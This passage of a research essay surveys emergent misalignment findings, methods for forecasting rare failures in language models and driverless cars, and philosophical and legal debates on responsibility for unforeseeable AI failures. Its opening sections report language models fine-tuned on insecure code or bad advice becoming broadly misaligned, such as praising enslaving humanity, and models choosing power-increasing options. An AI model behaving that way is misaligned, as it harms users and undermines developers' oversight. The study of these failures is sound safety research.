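- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it with bad financial advice and at first found that about 40 good examples reversed it. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid reversal largely disappeared once they matched the lengths. Wang and colleagues had also reported a quick reversal, after 120 examples of secure code, and it needs the same check.
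- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of only about 2 to 5 percent after training on insecure code. An "educational" control, in which the user has a legitimate reason to ask for such code, gave about 5 to 7 percent. Betley and colleagues had found that matched controls avoided the effect.
- *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the usual single rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and can mistake a loss of capability for a real change in behavior.

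The models trained on bad data differed from the originals in all of these studies that compared the two, so the effect seems real. Its size is much less certain, and we can't assume that a figure such as 20 percent holds for another model or set of questions.

### Is it the same phenomenon?

Emergent misalignment resembles goal misgeneralization in that the fine-tuned model still answers fluently and coherently. Its training examples also fit more than one rule, such as "write insecure code when someone asks for code" or "give harmful answers whatever the subject".

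Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure that occurs despite correct feedback in training. CoinRun's reward was correct, but the insecure code in the Betley experiment was bad by design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the name goal misspecification for cases where the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. The Betley experiment starts from an objective nobody would want in a product, and the surprise is how far the resulting behavior spreads. It resembles goal misgeneralization because it is also unclear what a model should learn from the training examples, but the fault in the training is different.

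It can be hard to tell whether a real system learned the wrong goal from good feedback or was trained on faulty feedback. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. It may have seen few harmful requests in training and applied "be informative" too broadly. But OpenAI had told its raters to prioritize helpfulness during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault.

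### What a designer could have foreseen

Anyone could have spotted the ambiguity in CoinRun before training began by listing the coin positions, which were all at the end of the level. Similar checks would have shown that Gopher's ten dialogues all had two unknowns and that the guide bot never made a mistake.

Predicting which goal the agent will learn is harder. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their theory shows only that both outcomes are possible. Langosco and colleagues offer a rule of thumb, that training favors substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or bring success more often. Such reasoning can work. Researchers proposed two ways to produce this failure, a game in 2019 in which an agent hoards keys it doesn't need and the cheese maze in 2020, and both later produced it. In another maze, though, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between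 a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, and nothing in the reward indicated that color would matter more than shape.

A designer who suspects that the coin's position matters can move the coin and watch what happens, which is much easier than predicting the result from theory. The difficulty is knowing what to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants rather than the meetings its user prefers. The absence of a pandemic was constant throughout its training, as were countless other facts that no tester would think to change. Nobody knows how often such constants cause trouble, because researchers built many of the published examples to fail.

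Emergent misalignment was much less foreseeable at first. Betley and colleagues found it by accident, according to Li and colleagues. A company that fine-tuned a model on flawed code in 2024 could have expected it to write flawed code, but hardly to praise enslaving humanity. This kind of failure and some of the conditions that produce it have been publicly known since 2025. In Wang and colleagues' tests, mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code used for training was bad. The persona feature was already stronger at 5 percent, when the behavioral test still detected no misalignment, so a developer with access to the model's internals could have had an early warning.

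Developers can now estimate in advance which questions are most at risk. Li and colleagues measured their distances in the model before fine-tuning, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's earlier internal activity could predict its later scores on particular questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misbehavior spreads further from tasks the model had learned well. But the correlation of −0.73 is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best-performing network layer, so it overstates how well anyone can predict a single answer. Li and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning, on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so a company that trains a much larger model by reinforcement learning cannot yet rely on their ranking.

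## How much about these failures can be predicted before deployment?

Any measured error rate above zero shows that some failure will occur. A developer who calls a failure unforeseeable must therefore mean that she could not have known how often the system would fail, under what conditions, or on which input. Some of this is fairly easy to forecast, and some is impossible to forecast.

### Forecasting accuracy in a new setting

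The error bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved permits almost any result in a new setting, but real models are often more predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on both held-out data and data from a different distribution. For many shifts, when each model's accuracy on the new data was plotted against its held-out accuracy, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and new photographs that other researchers had gathered by closely following the original procedure. Across 1,060 models, held-out accuracy accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new photographs. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4 percent.

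The line is straight only on a rescaled axis. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 95 percent becomes 1.645. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b

For the new CIFAR-10 photographs, the slope a is about 0.842 and the intercept b is about −0.216. For a model with 95 percent held-out accuracy, the line gives 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169, which corresponds to 87.9 percent accuracy on the new photographs. For a model with 90 percent held-out accuracy, it gives 80.6 percent. Changing a model's type, size or training time moved it along the same line.

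A developer who knew a and b could predict how much accuracy her next model would lose. But she needs labelled data from the new setting to find a and b, and she could use that data to measure the model's accuracy directly.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to do without the labels. Two networks agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so anyone can count agreements without knowing the right answers. When accuracy lies on a line, the agreement between pairs of networks also lies on a line, with nearly the same a and b. The simplest version of the method has three steps:

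1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on held-out data and on unlabelled data from the new setting.
2. Fit a line to these pairs of figures, which gives a and b.
3. Put the held-out accuracy of the model into the formula.

For the CIFAR-10 example, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For the model with 95 percent held-out accuracy, it predicts 88.6 percent accuracy on the shifted data, less than a percentage point from the figure from the labelled data.

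A refined version had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on the eight shifts where the line held. The paper's summary lists these errors as 2 points or less, but two of them are larger in its results. On two shifts where the line did not hold, the error was about 5 points. The developer can at least check for this, because the agreements will not lie on a line either. She also doesn't need to train dozens of networks, because copies of a single network saved at different stages of training worked almost as well.

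### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. One was a set of breast tissue images in which models had to recognize tumors. Models with 95 percent held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50 percent, the same as guessing, to 95 percent on images from a new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and scanned the tissue. On wildlife camera photographs, networks first trained on a broader image collection followed a different line from those that were not. Most developers now start from such pretrained networks, so a line fitted to older models may mislead them.

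The researchers also proved that a line appears in a simplified mathematical setting if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. Shortcuts plausibly violate this condition, because removing the grass from behind the cows changes the feature that some of the models rely on.

Later work supports this suspicion. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better held-out scores do worse in the new setting. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the line appears so often because popular test sets leave out harmful changes in shortcuts.

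Average accuracy can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using four collections, and tested them on a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on held-out images and accuracy on the new ones was 0.86 across all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 that the researchers found by searching for the opposite trend. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and on those with an enlarged space between the lungs. In a separate set of wildlife camera photographs, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, in which animals were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

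These results need some caution because a search for a bad subset will tend to find one. The researchers did confirm the trend on models they had not used in the search, and random subsets showed no such reversal. In one of their datasets, the clearly reversed subset contained only about 6 percent of the images. A negative correlation also shows the direction of a trend but not its size. The other 16,433 X-rays must have produced the overall improvement, so accuracy on the 55,000 may have fallen only slightly as models got better.

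*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for forecasting performance from unlabelled data, including one based on agreement, on 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most did well on artificially corrupted images, but most failed under natural shifts, such as a new camera location or a different population. Earlier studies had relied largely on artificial corruptions, which probably made the methods look better than they are.

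Unless the failure rate is extremely low, labelling a sample from the new setting is still the dependable way to estimate it. If a detector misses 33 percent of pedestrians at night, a sample of 1,000 labelled night-time pedestrians gives the miss rate with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. But the sample has to include enough examples from rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes tests of methods for correcting shortcuts, mostly with only two validation images from each minority group. The validation scores greatly overestimated performance, and for the more complex shortcuts they sometimes favored the wrong settings.

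### When testing finds no failures

Deaths are so rare that a test may well include none, but a clean record still sets an upper limit on the rate. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives −n ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.0, and since −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small, p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A detector that finds 3,000 pedestrians in a row probably misses fewer than one in 1,000.

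*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the death rate for ordinary driving in the United States, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that the driverless rate is no higher, the cars would have to drive n miles without a death, where 3/n = 1.09/100,000,000. That makes n about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night about twelve and a half years. With one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

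Showing that driverless cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20 percent improvement, but objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The 275 million miles come from the binomial formula above, so the objection does not apply to them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving the fleets of the time could not establish the cars' death rate before they went on sale.

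Developers can reduce the amount of testing they need by concentrating on dangerous situations. DNV, which sells safety assurance, gives the example of one car following another in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Random testing consists almost entirely of uneventful driving, while the danger lies in sudden braking at short distances. An engineer can simulate sudden braking a thousand times as often as it occurs and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. This gives an accurate crash rate if the simulation is realistic and the engineer knows how often drivers brake that way. The method does not help with dangers that nobody thought to simulate.

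### Rare behavior in language models

A company can test a language model on a few thousand questions and then receive billions from users. If it sees no failures in 900 questions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.33 percent on the failure rate, which would still allow 300 failures in 90,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, get more information from the same test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question that produced a safe answer may produce a harmful one on another attempt. The researchers estimate the probability of the harmful answer for every question, even if none occurred.

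The researchers then look at how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. In their data, its logarithm usually shrinks toward zero by about the same factor each time the number of questions rises tenfold. They fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance (10⁻⁶) of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the trend continues, the exponent will be about −2.67 for 10,000 questions and −1.78 for 100,000, or chances of roughly 1 in 460 and 1 in 60.

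One method was used to forecast misuse involving requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When it forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings for this task, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the questions.

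Another experiment is closer to ordinary use. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to generate 100,000 sets of instructions that turn a model into an assistant for sales, medicine or other work. They then forecast how likely the worst of these was to make the model choose a harmful option, such as one that increased its own power. Where no instructions in the test set had made such a choice more likely than not, the forecast probability was off by 0.14 on average. The questions were multiple choice, and the models date from 2024. The largest forecast was for a thousand times as many instructions as in the test set, a far smaller increase than deployment to billions of users would involve.

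These results weaken the claim that a behavior was unforeseeable because it never appeared in testing. The developer can estimate how risky the worst question will be but cannot predict its content.

### Events of a type nobody has logged

A similar method, the Good–Turing estimate, gives the approximate chance that the next event will be of a type not yet seen. Suppose a company has logged 10,000 unusual events from test drives and sorted them into types, such as "mattress on the road" or "traffic light on a moving truck". If 400 of the types appear only once, that chance is about 400/10,000, or 4 percent, for the next unusual event.

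This works because an event picked at random from the log has a 4 percent chance of being one of the 400 one-off events, whose types don't appear among the other 9,999. The next event on the road has about the same chance of being a new type, provided that the world keeps producing events in the same way.

The 4 percent covers all the missing types together, whether there are ten or ten thousand. It does not identify any of them or show how many are dangerous. The estimate also depends on how the company sorts events into types. If analysts divide "pedestrian at night" by clothing, street lighting and walking speed, many more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. A company that uses very broad types can get the estimate close to zero without learning anything more about the road.

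### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers have a standard for finding dangerous conditions. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with dangers that arise when no part of the car is broken but its design cannot handle the situation. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For a night-time pedestrian detector, the four groups might look like this:

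| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person in dark clothes on an unlit road | A person on a well-lit crossing where the detector passed its tests |
| Unknown | A person in reflective strips, before the IIHS tested them | An untested situation that the detector would handle |

The developer analyzes and tests the known hazardous scenarios, then improves the design or restricts where the system may operate. She also searches for unknown ones, for example by test driving, running varied simulations and studying past accidents, and can deal with any she finds in the same way. Before release, she has to argue that the risk from both known and unknown scenarios is acceptably low. Under the standard, it is therefore foreseeable that some hazardous scenarios will remain unidentified.

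In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) consider this kind of approach too narrow for cars without drivers because, in their view, industry standards emphasize specifically identified hazards and assume a human supervisor can handle any the engineers missed.

A search for failures achieves less when each remaining scenario is rarer. Koopman (2018), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, compared two cases in slides for a NASA workshop. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the company tests for a billion miles and fixes whatever it finds. In the first case, there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The company sees each type about ten times and can fix nearly all of them. In the second, there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The company sees only 1 percent of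 the types, so after it fixes those, a surprise still occurs every 1.01 million miles.

The second case is an example of a heavy tail, in which very rare events are so numerous that together they account for much of the risk. Combinations of ordinary things can produce a heavy tail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case for a robotaxi. Ten features of a street scene, each with five common values, can combine in almost ten million ways. Koopman's slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and the two cases are hypothetical, so they don't establish how heavy the tail is on real roads. His 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, adds that testers can do better by generalizing from the surprises they meet to whole classes of unusual situations.

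A company could use its own log to find out which of Koopman's cases it resembles. In either case, the log would contain about 1,000 surprises. With 100 types, almost none would appear only once, and the Good–Turing estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would appear only once, and the estimate would be 99 percent. The second company would know before selling any cars that nearly all the surprises its customers would meet would be new, although it could not list them.

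### What a developer can know, and at what cost

A developer can forecast the rate of common failures in a setting she can sample by labelling perhaps a thousand examples. Measuring the rate of deaths directly before release is too expensive, so she has to infer it from less serious failures and simulations, which requires assuming how often a less serious failure would have killed somebody.

Testing a dangerous condition is usually cheap once someone has thought of it. The IIHS needed only three cars, a dummy and some reflective strips to test pedestrian detection. A developer can't think of every condition, but she can estimate how much she has missed, and restrict the system or stop selling it if the estimate is too high.

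No method described here identifies the specific inputs on which a deployed system will fail. Most of those inputs don't exist yet, and the developer would also need to know the right answer to recognize a failure in advance. If she did find a failing input during testing, she could usually correct the system or keep it away from such inputs, so the failures that reach customers are mostly ones nobody had found, even when the testing was careful. Once the system is deployed, software may still be able to flag an unfamiliar input when it arrives.

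The available forecasts also assume a stable environment. The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate require that events keep occurring with the same probabilities, so even 275 million miles without a death would be weak evidence about how a car responds to riders of a new kind of scooter introduced afterwards. An agreement line is valid only for the setting that supplied the unlabelled data. Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and users' questions come from the same distribution. They suggest a small trial release to bring the two closer, but acknowledge that this does not account for changes over time. New software can also invalidate an estimate, because the old test record describes a different system.

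## Does not knowing which failure will occur excuse the people who deployed the system?

Developers almost never know in advance which specific failure will occur. Whether that excuses them morally is a separate question from whether they are legally liable, because a person can deserve blame without breaking any law, or owe compensation without being at fault.

Suppose two developers, Alice and Bob, each decide when a company's pedestrian detector is ready for sale. Alice's team collected night images, tested the detector on thousands of pedestrians in varied clothes and lighting, and hired outsiders to look for unexpected failures. She published the night-time miss rate and released the detector only when she had good evidence that cars with it would hit fewer people than cars without it. Bob's team trained and tested only on daytime images. The test score was high, and he never thought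 to ask how the detector would perform at night.

In autumn 2024, one of Alice's cars hits a woman wearing reflective strips, a few months before the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety showed that such strips can prevent a car from braking automatically for a pedestrian. One of Bob's cars hits a man wearing a dark coat on an unlit road. Neither developer could have known that their detector would miss that particular person that evening.

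### The knowledge condition

Most philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for a harm only if she caused it, had some control over whether it happened, and knew or should have known that it could result from her actions. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) calls the last requirement the epistemic condition, and others call it the knowledge condition. It explains why we excuse someone who spoils a surprise party if nobody told him it was a surprise.

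The argument that OOD failures defeat this condition is short:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. Nobody could have foreseen the particular failure that caused this harm.
3. So nobody is responsible for the harm.

Matthias's responsibility gap depends on a similar argument. The conclusion follows only if the first premise requires foresight of the particular failure, which is much more than the knowledge condition usually requires. In Goetze's version, a person meets the condition if they should have known that the harm was a possible result, even an improbable one. Bob should have known that a detector nobody had tested in the dark might miss people there.

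### How specific must the earlier foresight be?

By the time of the crash, neither developer has any control over the car. Philosophers handle such cases by tracing, which bases responsibility for a later outcome on an earlier free choice. A drunk driver may be too impaired to avoid a pedestrian, but he chose to drink, and everyone knows that alcohol makes driving dangerous. Similarly, Alice and Bob each chose to release a detector when the general danger was public knowledge.

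Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many such earlier choices don't meet the knowledge condition. In his example, 15-year-old Jeff decides to act like a jerk because he thinks it will attract girls. It works, and the habit becomes part of his character. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off employees cruelly because he has become too insensitive to do otherwise. Jeff seems blameworthy, but he could not have foreseen those layoffs as a teenager. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose. The last option would help both Alice and Bob.

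Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that it depends on how we describe the outcome. They offer three descriptions:

- Jeff fires these employees on this day in this manner.
- Jeff fires some employees somewhere in a despicable manner because of his character.
- Jeff treats some people poorly because of his character.

The young Jeff could have foreseen the third, and they argue that this is enough. For Bob, the matching description is that his cars will hit people at night because the detector was never trained on night images. He could easily have foreseen that, so on this view, not knowing about the particular man doesn't excuse him.

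Fischer and Tognazzini give no general rule for how broad the description may be, but there has to be a limit. Every developer can foresee that "the software will make some mistake", so if a description that broad were enough, the knowledge condition would excuse nobody. A plausible limit is that the foresight must be specific enough to act on. If Bob had considered that the detector might fail at night, he could have collected night images or warned his customers.

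Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, adds that people can be to blame for a specific harm even if they could foresee only the general kind of harm. A drunk driver who hits Carmen's car is to blame for her whiplash, not just for the fact that an accident occurred. Likewise, Bob would be to blame for the man's injuries as well as for selling a poor detector.

Suppose, though, that Bob's car had hit the woman in reflective strips. Tests like Alice's would not have saved her, since they didn't in Alice's case. The broad description still fits, so tracing appears to make Bob responsible for her injuries, even though he could say that his carelessness made no difference. Andrew Khoury's view, as Shabo describes it, avoids this problem. Khoury holds that we are to blame for what we do and not for its consequences, which matter only as evidence of how much we cared. Bob would then be equally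 blameworthy whoever his car hit, and even if it hit nobody.

Shabo's own objection to Fischer and Tognazzini concerns harms with no clear moment of choice. His character Greg copies arrogant classmates without deciding to, and over the years he loses the ability to care about people he considers beneath him. As an adult, he recommends needless job cuts for the chance of a slightly larger bonus. Shabo goes through twelve points in Greg's life and finds none at which Greg should have foreseen this, yet Greg seems as blameworthy as Jeff. Shabo tentatively suggests keeping the foreseeability requirement for cases like drunk driving and dropping it for the slow formation of character.

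Training data can go wrong the way Greg did, through many small decisions that each look harmless. But a product also has a release date, and whoever approves the release can ask where the data came from and what they leave out. This makes deployment more like deciding to drink than like growing up.

Another of Vargas's cases is closer to Alice's. Ruben comes home after a few beers, throws his four-year-old niece in the air as he often does, and drops her. Fischer and Tognazzini say he couldn't have foreseen that he would drop her this time, but he could have foreseen that he might. Alice knew her detector might miss someone, and she had even published its miss rate. So under tracing, neither developer can use ignorance as an excuse.

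Alice and Bob don't necessarily both deserve blame, because people often take foreseeable risks for good reasons. Matt King thinks that recklessness or negligence can fully explain responsibility in these cases without tracing, a view that *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) disputes. On King's view, we would ask only whether the release was reckless or negligent. Bob's was negligent, and nothing in Alice's conduct suggests that hers was.

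### Conscious and opaque ignorance

Developers can be ignorant in different ways. Wilholt (2020), in *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, treats conscious ignorance as a set of questions. A person is consciously ignorant about a question if she meets five conditions:

1. She understands the question and is aware of it.
2. She doesn't know a correct answer.
3. The question has a correct answer.
4. She believes that she doesn't know it.
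5. She believes that the question has an answer.

All other ignorance is opaque. Columbus, for instance, asked how far Japan was from the Canary Islands and wrongly thought he knew. The true distance was almost five times his estimate, so he failed the fourth condition.

Alice meets all five conditions for the question "Which pedestrians will the detector miss?", so not knowing which failure will occur is usually conscious ignorance. If nobody on her team had thought to ask about reflective strips, her ignorance about them was opaque, although she knew there would be dangers she hadn't thought of. If Bob assumed that his daytime score applied at all hours, he was more like Columbus, and his ignorance was opaque to him even though crash studies had already documented the problem.

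Opaque ignorance may seem the better excuse. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine describes Ramona, a hypothetical demolition worker who destroys a factory with someone still inside. If she believed the building was empty and wasn't to blame for her mistake, she may be fully excused. If she was unsure, she has at most a partial excuse, because she should have waited until she was convinced it was empty. If we apply this reasoning directly to the detectors, Alice has less of an excuse than Bob, because she knew that there were things she didn't know.

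But Ramona can wait for someone to search the factory, whereas Alice can't check every pedestrian her cars will meet. If she had to be sure that the detector would miss nobody, she could never sell it, even if it saved lives. Her conscious ignorance instead gives her a duty to look for answers where she can and to limit the damage where she can't. Bob has a full excuse only if he wasn't to blame for his mistaken belief.

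Goetze contrasts two philosophers' views on when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman thinks blame for acting in ignorance always traces back to an earlier act the person knew was wrong. On this view, Bob is to blame if he skipped a night test he knew he ought to run, but perhaps not if he never thought of it. George Sher thinks a person can be to blame without ever having been aware of doing wrong, if the ignorance comes from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make him who he is. Rudy also objects, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, that accounts like Zimmerman's take too narrow a view of control.

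Zimmerman's view is hard to accept when applied to people whose job includes checking for danger, because those who thought least about it would have the best excuse. Fischer and Tognazzini's version of tracing avoids this result because it can trace responsibility back to an omission. In their example, a woman forgets a close friend's birthday. She never chose to forget, but she is responsible because she didn't mark the date on her calendar or set a reminder. Similarly, Bob never chose to ignore the dark, but he could have asked whether anyone had tested the detector at night.

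### Kiener's abundance of responsible people

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm from AI leaves no responsibility gap, because a great many people are responsible for it. By "responsible" he means answerable, which differs from blameworthy. An answerable person can properly be asked to explain and justify her conduct, and often owes that explanation to the people she harmed. Kiener holds that anyone who causes or contributes to a harm is answerable for it if she had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even when she was not at fault and did not foresee the particular harm.

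Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, we would think him callous. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed. Kiener draws on John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, the same reason still counts in favor of doing the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. Other philosophers, such as David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgment.

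Kiener then considers cases involving more people. Carol designs software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for safe conditions. Dan, the car's owner, fits fuel-saving tires that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires alone would have caused the crash, but Kiener considers Carol and Dan both answerable for all of it. The size of each person's contribution may affect how strongly they are obliged to explain, but not whether they are answerable. The same applies to testers, interface designers, regulators and others whose work contributed.

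On this view, Alice, Bob and many of their colleagues are all answerable. Alice can show her test results and explain why she thought the remaining risk was acceptable. But Bob has to admit that he never tested at night, and Kiener allows for blame when an inquiry reveals this kind of fault.

Kiener acknowledges that when many people are responsible, it is impractical to call them all to account and arbitrary to pick out a few. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, describe how the human closest to an accident, often an operator who was supposed to step in, can become the scapegoat for people who had more influence over the system. They stress that causing a harm doesn't by itself make anyone blameworthy. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position can volunteer to take responsibility, which allows others to hold her answerable without treating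 her unfairly. A company could choose that person before releasing the system.

### What remains of the gap

Kiener's argument still leaves room for a gap in blame, and Alice's case is the strongest example. She took reasonable care and published the remaining risk. Suppose that regulators also reviewed her figures and agreed that the detector should go on sale, and the woman in reflective strips was injured anyway.

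Fischer and Tognazzini's birthday example supports the view that nobody is to blame. Suppose the woman had marked her calendar, set an email reminder and stuck a note on her bathroom mirror, and still forgot. They think she would no longer be responsible, because she had taken all reasonable precautions. If the same is true of Alice, and everyone else involved was just as careful, then nobody is to blame when the product injures somebody, even though the people who sold it knew that it would.

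Alice differs from the forgetful friend because she released the product that carried the risk. She also differs from the lorry driver, who can honestly expect to hit nobody. Because a whole fleet was using her detector, she was nearly certain that it would miss someone, so she can't plead ignorance. She can instead offer the justification that people are safer with the detector than without it.

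That justification would be weaker if a cheap change could have prevented many of the remaining crashes, or if drivers relied on the braking and paid less attention. Publishing the miss rate helps because it lets buyers and regulators judge the risk, but the woman crossing the road never agreed to that risk. Alice's best reply is that the detector made pedestrians safer overall, and that the woman would probably have been no safer in front of a car without it.

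Kiener also questions whether anything is missing when nobody is to blame. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call that a responsibility gap, because we don't expect anyone to be. He argues that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why we would also need to blame them. The functions of blame that Goetze lists, such as getting wrongdoers to recognize the moral reasons they ignored and to do better next time, require a wrongdoer, so they don't show that we need blame where nobody did wrong. If Alice acted well, blaming her would be unfair, just as it would be unfair to blame the lorry driver. The gap in her case is real, but careful people caused blameless accidents long before machine learning.

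Alice still has obligations even if she isn't to blame. Goetze accepts that no human may be blameworthy for the harm an autonomous system causes, which seems right for Alice but too generous to Bob. Goetze still argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for such harm because their agency is specially connected to the systems they develop. On the Blog of the APA, Frye lists what a company owes after a harm it could not foresee: a quick remedy, open communication, fair compensation and changes that make a repeat less likely. Alice would owe the woman all of these. She also now knows about reflective strips, so she would have much less of an excuse if the detector missed the next person wearing them.

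## Does negligence law require that the particular failure was foreseeable?

Negligence law doesn't usually require the particular failure to have been foreseeable. Courts in England and the United States generally ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen the type of harm. Under that rule, Bob can't defend himself by saying he knew nothing about the man in the dark coat. But lawyers can argue about how broadly to describe the type of harm. An injured person who wins that argument still has to prove that the developer was careless.

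### Where foreseeability enters an American case

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, lists five things that an injured person must prove in a negligence case in an American state court: she suffered an injury, the defendant owed her a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach was a cause of her injury in fact, and it was also the "proximate" cause, meaning that the connection was close enough to justify liability. Courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause.

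The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and if the judge finds none, the case ends before a jury considers it. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railroad guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, and a bystander some distance away was hurt. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to a person in her position. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty of care to people in general, and that the jury should consider foreseeability under proximate cause.

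Most American states still consider foreseeability when they decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care, but Arizona, Wisconsin and a few others no longer do. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, also excludes foreseeability from that decision. Abungu relies on a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that most courts examine the particular plaintiff's injury or risk, and that only a handful consistently consider whether conduct like the defendant's creates some general range of harm.

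The jury normally decides whether there was a breach. Jurors consider how likely an injury would have seemed to a reasonable person, how severe it might have been, and what precautions were available. Most courts don't require that the exact injury was foreseeable. Cardi gives the example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally careless.

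The jury usually decides proximate cause as well. Section 29 of the Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In its best-known example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Giving her the gun was careless because it might go off, so the hunter isn't liable for the toe. Similarly, skipping night tests is careless because a car may hit somebody in the dark. If the detector's computer overheats and burns the car's owner, that injury doesn't result from the risk that made skipping the tests careless.

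### The general-type-of-harm rule

English courts once held careless people liable for the direct results of their carelessness, even unforeseeable ones. In the *Polemis* case of 1921, stevedores let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark. The spark lit petrol vapor, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have anticipated the spark. The Court of Appeal still held the ship's charterers liable, because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness.

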